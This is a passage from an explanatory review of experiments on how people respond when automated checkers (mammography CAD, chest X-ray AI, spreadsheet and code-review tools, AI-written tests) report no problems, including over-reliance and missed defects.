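The chest X-ray study also included a small test of clean reports. The system drew no boxes on twelve images that showed a nodule or mass. With the system, two of the three radiologists judged slightly more of these images correctly than without it (8 rather than 7, and 7 rather than 5), while the third judged far fewer correctly (2 rather than 8).

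That third radiologist agreed with the system on about 95% of all images, compared with 71% and 77% for the others. This radiologist also read fastest and covered the least lung, both with and without boxes, so the quick style was not simply a response to the system. Together, these results suggest that the radiologist relied on the boxes for much of the search. But the main gaze analysis excluded the images with missed nodules, so it cannot show whether the radiologist overlooked the nodules or saw and dismissed them.

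This system's clean reports also deserved less trust than most, because 12 of the 60 images with no boxes, or one in five, had a nodule or mass. An average over three people and 12 images is almost no evidence about radiologists in general. The variation between readers is more informative, because it suggests that the same clean report can nearly end one reader's search without affecting another's.

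### Satisfaction of search

People also stop searching because they have found something. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for failing to keep looking after identifying one abnormality. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites a classification of 1,269 errors from case reviews at a US Army medical centre, in which reviewers attributed 22% of the errors to this cause.

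Satisfaction of search, in which finding one defect makes people less likely to find others, happens even without a checker. A clean report has no findings, so it cannot trigger this effect, but a report that flags some defects and misses others could. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, some students may have dealt with the false alarm and stopped looking. If so, the false alarm caused them to miss the dangerous medicine, and the lack of a warning on that medicine had little to do with it.

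To separate satisfaction of search from reassurance by the checker, researchers could plant two defects in the same piece of work. A checker would mark the first defect for one group, and the other group would have to find it themselves. If people who found the first defect missed the second equally often in both groups, satisfaction of search would be enough to explain the misses. More misses in the group with the checker would suggest that people also took the lack of a second mark as reassurance.

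Satisfaction of search also differs from inattentional blindness. A radiologist who stops after finding one tumour knows there might be another, whereas inattentional blindness involves missing something unexpected, such as a gorilla. This difference may matter when choosing reviewers. Hults and colleagues report that people who do well on tests of vigilance and attention are less likely to miss a second target, but an analysis of 38 articles found little evidence that standard measures of cognitive ability predict who notices something completely unexpected.

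Another category in the Army classification, "satisfaction of report", is closer to the case of a clean report. Reviewers attributed 6% of the errors to it. In these errors, a radiologist relies uncritically on a colleague's earlier report and repeats its mistake. The lower percentage does not mean the effect is weaker than satisfaction of search, because the percentages depend on how often radiologists had an earlier report and on reviewers' judgements, after the fact, about why a colleague had missed something.

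## Experiments with spreadsheet, writing and code checkers

Reviews of past errors leave the causes uncertain, so experiments are more informative. Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues gave some people a tool that looks for faulty formulas and had others work without one (*Spreadsheet Debugging*).

### A tool that highlighted four of nine faults

The researchers recruited 59 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to find every faulty formula in a cost-estimate spreadsheet from Enron, the American energy company. The spreadsheet had 50 formulas. One was wrong in the original, and the researchers put errors in eight others.

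Twenty people worked without a checker. The other 39 had SmellChecker, an Excel add-on that uses machine learning to estimate how likely each formula is to be wrong and colours the suspicious ones. It bases its estimates on features such as the number of cells a formula refers to. The researchers arranged for it to colour four of the nine faulty cells and none of the correct ones.

All 39 participants had a manual saying that the tool might not find everything. The software repeated this warning to 19 of them, who had to tick a box before starting to acknowledge that SmellChecker detects only certain types of fault. When they clicked "Finish", they saw a message saying that the tool does not necessarily highlight every fault, and they had the chance to go back.

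| Average per person | No tool | Tool | Tool with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found, out of 9 | 5.60 | 4.05 | 6.26 |
| False alarms | 2.40 | 0.05 | 3.15 |
| Minutes spent | 11.28 | 6.39 | 10.85 |

People who had the tool without the warnings found fewer faults than people who had no tool, and they stopped after little more than half the time. Most of them reported only the four coloured cells. Together, the 20 people in this group marked one correct formula as faulty, compared with 48 such mistakes in the group without a tool. They probably made so few of these mistakes because they had stopped judging formulas for themselves.

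The tool's sensitivity was 44%, and people without it found 62% of the faults. By the condition for harm, the tool could help only if its users found more than 32% of the faults it missed. The 20 users who got no warnings each had five missed faults to find, or 100 chances in total. Together they marked only nine uncoloured cells, so they found at most 9% of the missed faults.

A low figure like that can't be explained entirely by the tool having missed the hardest faults. The 20 people without a tool found 112 faults. At most 80 of these can have been in the four cells that the tool would have coloured, so they must have found at least 32 of the other 100. The same calculation for the group with warnings gives at least 45%, which is above the threshold. That group found more faults in total than the group without a tool, although the difference could be due to chance.

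The comparison group was not unusually skilled either. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) cites experiments in which people inspecting spreadsheets alone found 56% and 63% of the errors.

People without the tool kept going for almost twice as long as people with it, although everyone earned the same £7 however many faults they found. The flat payment therefore does not by itself explain why people with the tool stopped early. The missed faults also took little time to find. The group with warnings spent about four and a half minutes longer than the group without them and found 2.2 more faults each, or one for every two minutes.

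The warnings may also have made some people too suspicious, since the group that saw them raised the most false alarms. But among the 38 people with more than a year's experience of Excel, those with warnings raised about as many false alarms on average as those without a tool (2.53 and 2.60), and found more faults (7.07 and 6.10). Beginners may therefore be the ones who overreact to warnings, but these subgroups had only 11 to 14 people each, so this needs a larger test.

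After the final message, 57% of the group went back to the spreadsheet. The experiment cannot show whether that message would have been enough without the tick box, but it suggests that a sentence in a manual is not enough, because everyone with the tool had received one. Unlike the "Verify" label in Skitka's cockpit experiment, the final message would appear even if the tool coloured nothing.

### What the spreadsheet experiment says about confidence

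Afterwards, people who had used the tool rated their agreement with the statement "I am confident that the tool helped me in locating all faulty cells". Those without warnings were very confident, although they had missed more than half of the faults. Those with warnings averaged about 3 out of 5.

The warnings therefore reduced confidence, but the experiment cannot show that the tool had raised it, because people without the tool were not asked an equivalent question. The statement also combines two things, since someone could be sure of having found every fault without crediting the tool.

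Of the three groups, people who had the tool but got no warnings rated the task easiest and least time-consuming. They had in fact spent less time on it, so their ratings don't necessarily reflect a false sense of having finished.

The experiment used one spreadsheet, and its participants had no stake in the result. Everyone with the tool saw some coloured cells, so the experiment tested the effect of an unmarked part rather than a clean report. With no coloured cells, people might have become suspicious, since the researchers had just asked them to look for faults.

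### How sure people are without a checker

People who make spreadsheets tend to be too confident even when they have no checker. Panko (2003), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, gave business students a written description of a small company and asked them to build a two-year income statement from it. The 35 students who worked alone estimated, on average, an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one. Fifteen teams of three did better but were also too confident. They estimated a 13% chance of an error, and 27% of the teams had made one.

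Few people working alone got it right. When Panko showed one class the results and asked who had been among those few, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

This matters for judging clean reports because Bayes' rule starts from the chance of a defect before the check. Suppose one of these students ran the office's 60% checker from the earlier example and got a clean report. A student who started from 18% and updated correctly would put the chance of an error at 9%. Starting from the true rate of 86%, the answer is 73%. The gap comes entirely from the student's low starting estimate.

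In a second experiment, 55 students built two spreadsheets each and estimated their chance of error before and after the work. The average estimate fell from 49% to 38%. Panko suggests that people catch some errors as they work and come to feel that they are good at catching them. Finishing the task might have the same effect. If the first explanation is right, someone who corrects the problems a checker lists and runs it again may already feel surer before the clean report appears.

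Before they began, 28 of the students learned what share of earlier students had got each spreadsheet wrong (80% for one and 40% for the other). This made them less confident at the start. They put their own chance of error at 56%, compared with 37% for the rest. By the end, the two groups' estimates were closer, at 43% and 31%, a gap that could be due to chance. Seven of the 28 got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the other 27. Lower confidence may have led to better work, but the numbers are small, and three-quarters of the warned students still made an error.

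The students also had trouble combining small risks. On average, they put the chance of an error in any one cell at 12.5%. At that rate, the 42 cells in the larger task would almost certainly contain at least one error, yet the students' estimates for the whole spreadsheet were far lower. Someone who judges each formula to be probably right may wrongly conclude that the whole spreadsheet is probably right.

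Panko describes a 1996 study by Reithel and colleagues in which people had the most confidence in a spreadsheet that was long and neatly formatted, even though a longer spreadsheet has more places for errors. A screen on which a checker has coloured no cells might also raise confidence, but the study did not involve a checker.

### Spelling and grammar checkers

In 2005, Dennis Galletta of the University of Pittsburgh and his colleagues published an experiment in which 33 undergraduates proofread a one-page business letter. About half used Microsoft Word with spelling and grammar underlining, and the rest had no software. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported the average number of errors, with students grouped by their verbal scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test.

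| Verbal score | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 16 |
| Lower | 12.3 | 17 |

With the software, the better readers did almost as badly as the weaker ones. They seem to have stopped using most of their skill.

The totals include errors that the software led students to introduce as well as errors they missed. According to Panko, closer analysis showed that students with the software frequently made commission errors by accepting incorrect suggestions. Only mistakes with no underline bear on the effect of a clean report, and the totals do not separate these from the rest. The increase therefore does not establish that students trusted the absence of an underline. The groups were also small, with only about eight students in each after the 33 were divided by software and verbal score.

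A 2022 doctoral thesis from the University of Bath, *Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence*, found that people can also trust a writing aid too little. In five experiments, participants chose the better of two similar sentences or decided whether a single sentence was correct. An imperfect aid gave them advice and an estimate of how likely the advice was to be right.

People accepted more advice from a more reliable aid, even though nobody told them when its advice was right. They still relied too little on a highly reliable aid. Greater reliability also raised their confidence in their own answers. This confidence was partly justified, because they were surer of their correct answers than of their wrong ones.

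These results conflict less with the spreadsheet experiment than they seem to. Participants in the thesis had to judge every sentence, so they could notice when the advice matched their own opinion. Someone checking a spreadsheet may use the colours to decide which formulas to examine, and never form an opinion about the rest. People might therefore underuse advice about something they have already examined, but rely too much on the absence of a warning when deciding what to examine. This would also fit the digit-search experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, in which students gave the signals too little weight, but it doesn't explain why Galletta's students accepted bad suggestions.

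The closest thing to a clean report in everyday writing software is the message that a spelling check has finished. Microsoft once removed it from Word because it gave people nothing to do except click it away. According to Microsoft's *The Spelling Check Is Complete*, complaints began within hours, and Microsoft soon put it back. Without the message, people could not tell whether the check had finished or the program had stopped working. Their complaints do not show that they took the message as proof that the document was correct.

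### Code review with an automated first draft

In software companies, programmers usually read each other's code before it goes into use. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an automated review affects this work. They planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to faulty logic, in 12 short programs. Then 29 programmers with professional experience wrote 72 reviews.

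Participants wrote a third of the reviews from scratch. For another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). For the rest, they started from a review that covered every planted problem. The researchers had written these starting reviews themselves but presented them as automated.

Programmers reported a median of 50% of the planted problems both with and without ChatGPT's review. ChatGPT's reviews already contained an average of 42% of the problems, so if programmers kept all of these, they added only about 8 percentage points, or one in seven of the problems ChatGPT had missed. This figure is rough because it compares a median with an average. It puts ChatGPT's review almost exactly at the break-even point in the condition for harm.

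They did report more problems in total with ChatGPT's help (11.8 per review, compared with 7.7), but the additional ones were mostly minor.

The automated reviews also affected which parts of the code people commented on. Programmers who started from scratch commented on 484 different lines in total, and those who started from ChatGPT's reviews commented on 371. The second group mostly commented on places ChatGPT had already mentioned. Comments are only indirect evidence of attention, because a programmer can read a line carefully without commenting on it.

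Unlike the people with SmellChecker, these programmers did not finish sooner with ChatGPT's review. They took an average of 56 minutes with it and 42 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Programmers with the review spent some of their time reading its comments and checking whether they were right, so total time is a poor measure of how hard people search for problems the tool didn't report.

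The programmers also rated their confidence in each review from 1 to 5. The average was 3.5 when they reviewed from scratch, 3.7 when they had ChatGPT's review and 3.8 when they had the complete one. These differences were not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues suggest that a list of problems does not help people understand a program, and that this understanding may be what makes a reviewer confident.

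The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. After adjustment for experience and program, ChatGPT's review raised confidence by an estimated 0.1 points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.3 to a rise of about 0.5.

In one of its 12 reviews, ChatGPT reported no problems in a program that contained four planted ones. Anyone who started from that review received a false clean report. The researchers analysed it together with the other reviews. Separate results would have meant little, because each program had only two reviewers on average.

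### When programmers treat missing highlights as approval

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 programmers corrected code written by Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. One version of the tool highlighted the fragments that other programmers had most often changed, and another had no highlights. In interviews, several participants said they had taken a lack of highlights as a sign that the code was correct. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted".

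The highlights do not seem to have discouraged programmers from correcting the unmarked code. Programmers changed 13% of the unmarked fragments when the tool highlighted others, and 21% of all fragments when it highlighted nothing. But the 21% includes the fragments that the tool would have highlighted, and programmers changed nearly half of those even without highlights. The published averages imply that they changed about 13% of the rest, the same rate as with highlights.

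The interviews may still be accurate, because someone can read unmarked code less carefully and still make the same number of changes. The study did not record where people looked or how sure they were that the code was correct.

One of the tasks also shows why a checker can miss a serious defect. The program was supposed to write numbers in base 7. Deleting one character made it pass every test the researchers supplied, but it still failed in a special case the tests did not cover. The code for that case was missing, so there was nothing to highlight. Panko similarly notes that if someone leaves a cost out of a spreadsheet, no formula on the page is wrong.

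Eight of the 30 programmers submitted the base 7 program with this defect, and all eight had seen the tests pass. Three of them were among the nine who had the more useful highlights and two were among the 11 who had none, so the highlights made no clear difference.

### Judging the checks themselves

A test can pass because the program is correct or because the test is wrong. Programmers increasingly ask AI to write both the code and the tests, so they need to tell a good test from a bad one.

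In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) gave 86 Python programmers a series of short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and asked whether the assertion was right. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it is not.

The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. Years of experience did not predict accuracy.

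One function listed the items that two lists had in common. Its faulty assertion would reject a correct answer if an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion noticed the fault, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

Programmers averaged 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted a faulty assertion and 123 seconds when they caught one. In a follow-up study, 10 programmers thought aloud as they worked. They often compared an assertion with the function's description one condition at a time. When they suspected a fault, they usually looked for a counterexample, which takes longer than agreeing that the assertion looks right.

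Plain-English explanations did not help overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were more confident in their answers than with no explanation (4.25 compared with 3.99), but not more accurate. They judged 54% of these assertions correctly, compared with 63% without an explanation, though that difference could be due to chance.

This experiment included no assertions written by people, so it can't show whether the programmers trusted AI too readily or found faulty logic hard to spot. The programmers judged the assertions without seeing them pass or fail, so their high confidence was not a reaction to a clean report. But it suggests that many programmers would not notice when a clean report comes from a bad test.

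### Defective code that passes every check

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six small programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect but passed all the automatic checks, so participants saw a clean report on defective work. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

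Participants corrected the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks of this kind with usable results. In the other 43 they submitted defective code, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they missed the defect as when they corrected it. In the first half of the session, for example, their confidence averaged 4.12 and 4.30, respectively.

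Few participants had relied on the checks alone. The researchers used recordings and activity logs to work out how far each person had got.

| What happened in the 43 failures | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did nothing beyond the required checks | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Saw evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
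| Recognised the defect but did not correct it | 4 |

In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges and refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example in the instructions might not have exposed the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero. Many participants did extra checks without asking which requirement the existing checks might have left out.

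Participants spent almost twice as long on tasks where they corrected the defect as on those where they missed it (10.8 and 5.8 minutes), though some of that difference is the time it takes to make a correction. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was. The thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 when they caught it and 3.49 when they missed it.

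Halfway through, participants learned how their first three programs had done. They then corrected 18 of 35 defects, up from 10 of 36, but their average confidence on these tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Practice may explain some of the improvement. A researcher who had recorded only confidence would have seen almost no effect from the feedback.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants corrected the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the effect may be much smaller than it looks.

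Dissanayake and colleagues had no group that worked without the checks, and participants rated their confidence only after finishing. One participant said that when the checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". Others might have been just as confident without any checks, as Panko's students were.

### Measuring confidence before and after a clean report

No published experiment with spreadsheets, writing or code appears to have measured people's confidence in a piece of work before and after showing them a clean report on it.

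An experiment on the effect of a clean report would be fairly easy to run. People could inspect a spreadsheet and estimate the chance that it still contained an error. Half would then see a clean report, and the other half would see a notice that the checker had not run. Everyone would give a second estimate and could keep searching for as long as they liked. The group without a report is necessary because confidence can change for other reasons, such as more time to think.

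Percentages would measure confidence better than a scale from 1 to 5. Many people in these experiments were already at about 4 before any effect of a checker could be measured, which left little room for an increase. A percentage can also be compared with the correct answer. In the office example, a clean report should raise the chance that a spreadsheet is sound from 70% to 84%. Someone who went from 70% to 95% would be trusting the report too much, and someone who went from 70% to 75% would be trusting it too little. Participants would need to know the checker's error rates, or have enough practice with it to learn them.

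Asking for the first estimate could affect the result. Someone who has just written down a 30% chance of an error may be less willing to stop searching after the clean report. To measure this, the researchers could ask some participants for an estimate only at the end.

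## Reader studies in medical imaging

Medical imaging suits experiments on clean reports, because biopsies and later examinations reveal which images showed disease, and several people can read the same images with and without a checker. Radiologists have also long used checkers, and US regulators approved one for mammograms (breast X-rays) in 1998.

### How computer-aided detection works

In breast screening, a radiologist or another trained reader examines mammograms and decides whether to recall each woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scans the same images and marks regions that may show cancer, so that readers don't overlook them. The reader still has to judge whether a marked region is suspicious.

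One early tool, the R2 ImageChecker, marked about 90% of cancers in a test, but it also placed an average of two marks per case. Few women in screening have cancer, so nearly all of those marks were false alarms, and readers had to get used to dismissing them. Cases with no marks were less common than cases with marks.

In a British trial of this tool, 50 readers examined 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer, once with the software's marks and once without. The organisers told them to read the films as usual before looking at the marks. The software made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers recalled or how many healthy women they cleared. But it missed only about 15 of the cancers, too few to show how readers respond when it fails.

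### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied those failures in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, using a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. Among the cancer cases, the software had marked the cancer in 10, marked only other places in 11, and marked nothing in 9, so those 9 were false clean reports.

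Twenty readers from the trial examined the new set with the marks and recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with an average of 76% in the trial. To check whether the new cases were harder, the researchers asked 19 other readers to examine the same set without marks.

| Cases, by what the software had marked | Correct decisions with marks | Correct decisions without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
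| Cancer, marks only elsewhere (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The cases were hard, since even the readers without marks recalled only 68% of the cancers. Readers with marks recalled fewer still, by 25 percentage points when the report was falsely clean and by 13 points when the marks lay elsewhere. This is some evidence that a clean report does more harm than an unmarked part of a marked image, though the two rows contain different cancers, which may account for some of the difference.

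Six experienced readers looked at the cancers again, this time knowing where each one was, and the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably undetectable. Excluding those six cancers, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it. For cancers with marks elsewhere, the figures were 55% and 67%.

Excluding these cancers may have been overcautious. None of the 20 readers with the software recalled two of the cancers that the experienced readers thought hardly anyone would recall, but six of the 19 readers without it recalled one and four recalled the other. However, some of the readers who recalled them may have been reacting to a harmless feature elsewhere in the image.

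A bigger problem is that the readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Twelve of the 20 readers with marks were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. The readers with marks also did worse on cancers that the software had marked correctly, which a correct mark should not cause. That gap could be due to chance, but it may mean that this group was less willing to recall anyone, which would also explain why they cleared more of the healthy women.

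How serious this is depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gap for unmarked cancers, even without the six, is more than twice the gap for correctly marked ones (21 versus 9). In odds, the gaps are almost the same, since readers with the software had 0.42 times the odds of recalling an unmarked cancer and 0.47 times the odds of recalling a correctly marked one. If those readers had a stricter standard for recall, that could have produced much of this pattern even if the missing marks had no effect. Experiments in which the same people read with and without a checker avoid the problem.

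The software also failed far more often than usual. It missed 20 of the 30 cancers, and a third of the unmarked cases had cancer. In each set of cases from the earlier trial, only one or two of roughly ten unmarked cases had cancer. Readers had learned from those sets how far to trust the software, and nobody told them it would now do worse. The experiment therefore estimates the harm when the software misses a cancer, but not how often that harm occurs in practice.

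Many readers seem not to have noticed the change. Ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire, and five of those rated the marks more useful than before because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones. Eight thought the new cases were at least as easy as the old ones.

In the new set, the higher accuracy on healthy women was statistically significant only for cases without marks. Similarly, in the original trial, which compared each reader's decisions with and without the software, readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman without it tended to answer more accurately with it. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance about borderline cases, although the software's designers had meant it only to help find cancers. Such reassurance spares some healthy women a recall, but it also leads readers to send home some women who have cancer.

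### Weaker and stronger readers

The original trial's average also hid differences between readers. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) measured how well each of the 50 readers told cancers from healthy cases without the software. Each reader's score was the share of cancers they recalled minus the share of healthy women they recalled. The researchers rated each cancer's difficulty by how many readers had missed it without the software, then fitted a statistical model to see how the software's effect varied with skill and difficulty.

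With the software, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, which is less than one extra cancer per reader. The six strongest readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers, a loss of about two per reader.

The software had marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the difficult ones, so it gave the least help where strong readers had the most to lose. Without it, strong readers had found 40% of the difficult cancers and the other readers had found 29%. By the condition for harm given earlier, strong readers needed to find 19% of the difficult cancers that the software missed to match their unaided detection rate, while the others needed to find only 4%.

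This analysis was exploratory. The researchers chose the cutoffs between groups after seeing where the gains and losses fell in the model, and one group had only six people. Readers selected for high scores on one occasion also tend to score lower on the next, even if nothing else changes. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that this had much influence, because readers' skill scores were not significantly related to the share of cancers they recalled. But this is weak evidence, since the relationship fell only just short of significance.

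### A false "Normal" on chest X-rays

CAD reports a clean image by leaving it unmarked. An explicit verdict of "Normal" is a stronger claim. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when that verdict is wrong in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer.

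The first session had no AI. In the other three, each X-ray carried the word "Normal" or "Abnormal", which the experimenter also read aloud. The researchers had written these verdicts themselves and used the same ones in all three sessions, but the radiologists believed they were testing a different AI program each time. Twelve verdicts were wrong, as four X-rays with cancer were labeled "Normal" and eight without cancer were labeled "Abnormal".

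In one of the three sessions with AI, the experimenter told the radiologists that nobody would keep the AI's verdicts, while in the other two the verdicts would supposedly go on file. Every X-ray labelled "Abnormal" in one of those two sessions also had a box around the suspicious region.

| Session | Missed cancers among the 4 false "Normal" verdicts | False alarms among the 8 false "Abnormal" verdicts |
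|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI, verdicts kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI, verdicts deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI, verdicts kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

A false "Normal" from the AI greatly increased missed cancers in all three sessions. The same people read the same X-rays each time, so differences between groups of readers can't explain the rise, though they might in the mammography study. When the AI was right, the radiologists were more accurate with it than without it.

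The radiologists rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. Bernstein and colleagues had predicted that AI would raise confidence, and that boxes would raise it further, but they found minimal effects.

A "Normal" verdict may still have changed what the radiologists believed about the X-ray. Suppose a radiologist working alone recommends a scan and rates their confidence in that decision at 4. With the false verdict, the same radiologist recommends no scan and again rates their confidence at 4. They have gone from thinking that the X-ray probably shows something to thinking that it probably doesn't, but their rating is the same. Asking radiologists to estimate the chance that the patient had a tumour would have revealed such a change.

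It is not obvious why boxes would help with X-rays labelled "Normal", which never had one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes save effort on the images labelled "Abnormal" by showing the radiologist where to look, which leaves more attention for the rest. If that is right, designers could reduce the harm from clean reports by making findings easier to check.

The evidence for this is weak. The analysis covers only five of the six radiologists, because one had not fully believed the cover story. Each of the five read four X-rays with a false "Normal" per session, which makes 20 decisions, so the difference between 33.0% and 20.7% comes to two or three decisions. The session with boxes was also always the last, when the radiologists had already seen every X-ray three times, so they may have remembered some of the cancers or become better at finding them. Records of reading time or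 gaze could have tested the explanation more directly by showing whether the radiologists spent longer on the "Normal" images once the others had boxes.

Keeping the AI's verdicts on file had a clearer effect on false alarms than on missed cancers. Radiologists accepted a false "Abnormal" more often when they thought there would be a record (86.0% compared with 80.5%). Missed cancers also rose, from 26.7% to 33.0%, but that increase could be due to chance. The researchers suppose that fear of liability might make doctors reluctant to contradict an AI on the record. No real patient or lawsuit was at stake in the study, so the effect could be larger in a hospital.

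### Wrong advice from AI and from colleagues

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues also used fake AI advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

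| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram had a suggestion, so these gaps combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. Most of the errors were commission errors, in which readers accepted a stated category, so they are only indirect evidence about clean reports.

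Experience gave some protection in this experiment, while in the 2013 reanalysis the most skilled readers' performance fell the most. Both results can be true because an experienced radiologist can compare a wrong category with the image and reject it. In the reanalysis, the strong readers did worse on cancers that were hard to see and that the software had mostly failed to mark, so they often had no claim about the cancer's location to check against the image.

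Doctors do not always trust AI too much. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. They saw annotations from a first reader, which was either an AI or one of five other radiologists, and for half of the cases they knew which. After the researchers adjusted for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the AI, because the second readers overturned more of the AI's mistakes.

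Most of those mistakes were false alarms, and some may have been easy to recognise. Second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless lumps. The statistical model treated all wrong first readings alike, so an AI whose mistakes were easier to spot would have seemed to attract more scrutiny. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received identical wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount.

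In the screening study, knowing whether the first reader was a person or an AI seemed to help second readers correct errors. They corrected 19.1% of first readers' errors when they knew and 13.6% when they did not. The researchers chose at random when to disclose this information, so differences in the cases are unlikely to explain the gap.

The results for missed cancers are less encouraging. First readers, human and AI together, missed a cancer in 52 readings. Second readers found it in 20 of these (38%) and rejected 49% of the false alarms. The published counts do not show whether second readers were more sceptical of the AI when it had marked nothing, the comparison most relevant to clean reports.

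Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a study of 50,000 women from two British screening centres, reported the same problem. Radiologists who settled disagreements between the AI and a human reader correctly overruled many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women whose cancer was found later. Readers can therefore distrust an AI's findings and still trust its clean reports, and both lead to missed cancers.

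### Current mammography AI in test sets

More recent experiments have used real AI products and had the same people read with and without them. In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, ten readers with a median of 14 years' experience examined 60 cases alone and again with AI six weeks later. Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% alone and 39% with AI.

The readers' fixation rate in those cases fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, which seems too little to explain why they missed almost half of the cancers they had been finding. Some readers may have seen a cancer and dismissed it.

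With AI, the same readers also cleared more of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged (39%, up from 21%). According to *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the readers had little experience of working with AI, so their responses may change as they use it more. The test set was also unusual, because the AI had missed 14 of its 40 cancers.

A larger study found a smaller drop in detection. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, and discuss any case that one of them had flagged. Six weeks later, the radiologists repeated the work with AI. The share of cancers they recalled fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of healthy women they cleared rose from 67% to 86%. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had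 previously missed but missed 39 they had previously found. Average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

With AI, the radiologists dropped a suspicion in 168 readings and added one in only six. Ordinary inconsistency between two readings would have produced changes in both directions. The woman had cancer in 57 of the 168 readings. Almost all the dropped suspicions concerned images the radiologists had rated borderline, which suggests they used the AI to settle doubts about things they had already noticed.

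The radiologists were already unusually suspicious before the AI influenced them. In ordinary screening, the original readers of the same mammograms had recalled 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The AI's threshold suited ordinary screening, and its results moved the radiologists back towards that standard. As a result, they missed 23 more cancers overall but recalled 71 fewer healthy women. In real screening, where healthy women vastly outnumber those with cancer, the same shift might be worthwhile.

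### Low-risk ratings in routine screening

Test sets are a poor guide to the total effect of a checker. Pesapane reports in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that American hospitals adopted CAD widely, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. Test sets can also exaggerate harm, because researchers fill them with cases that the checker gets wrong.

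Such cases are much rarer in practice. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* applied an AI system to past screening in Norway. The 70% of examinations with the lowest risk scores contained only 1.8% of the cancers that screening had found, so readers who ignored all of those examinations would have missed at most that 1.8%. In the eye-tracking study, readers using the AI missed about 45% of the AI-missed cancers that they had found without it. A similar effect in Norway would mean missing roughly 0.8% of the cancers found, or 1 in 120, although the two AI systems and their thresholds differ.

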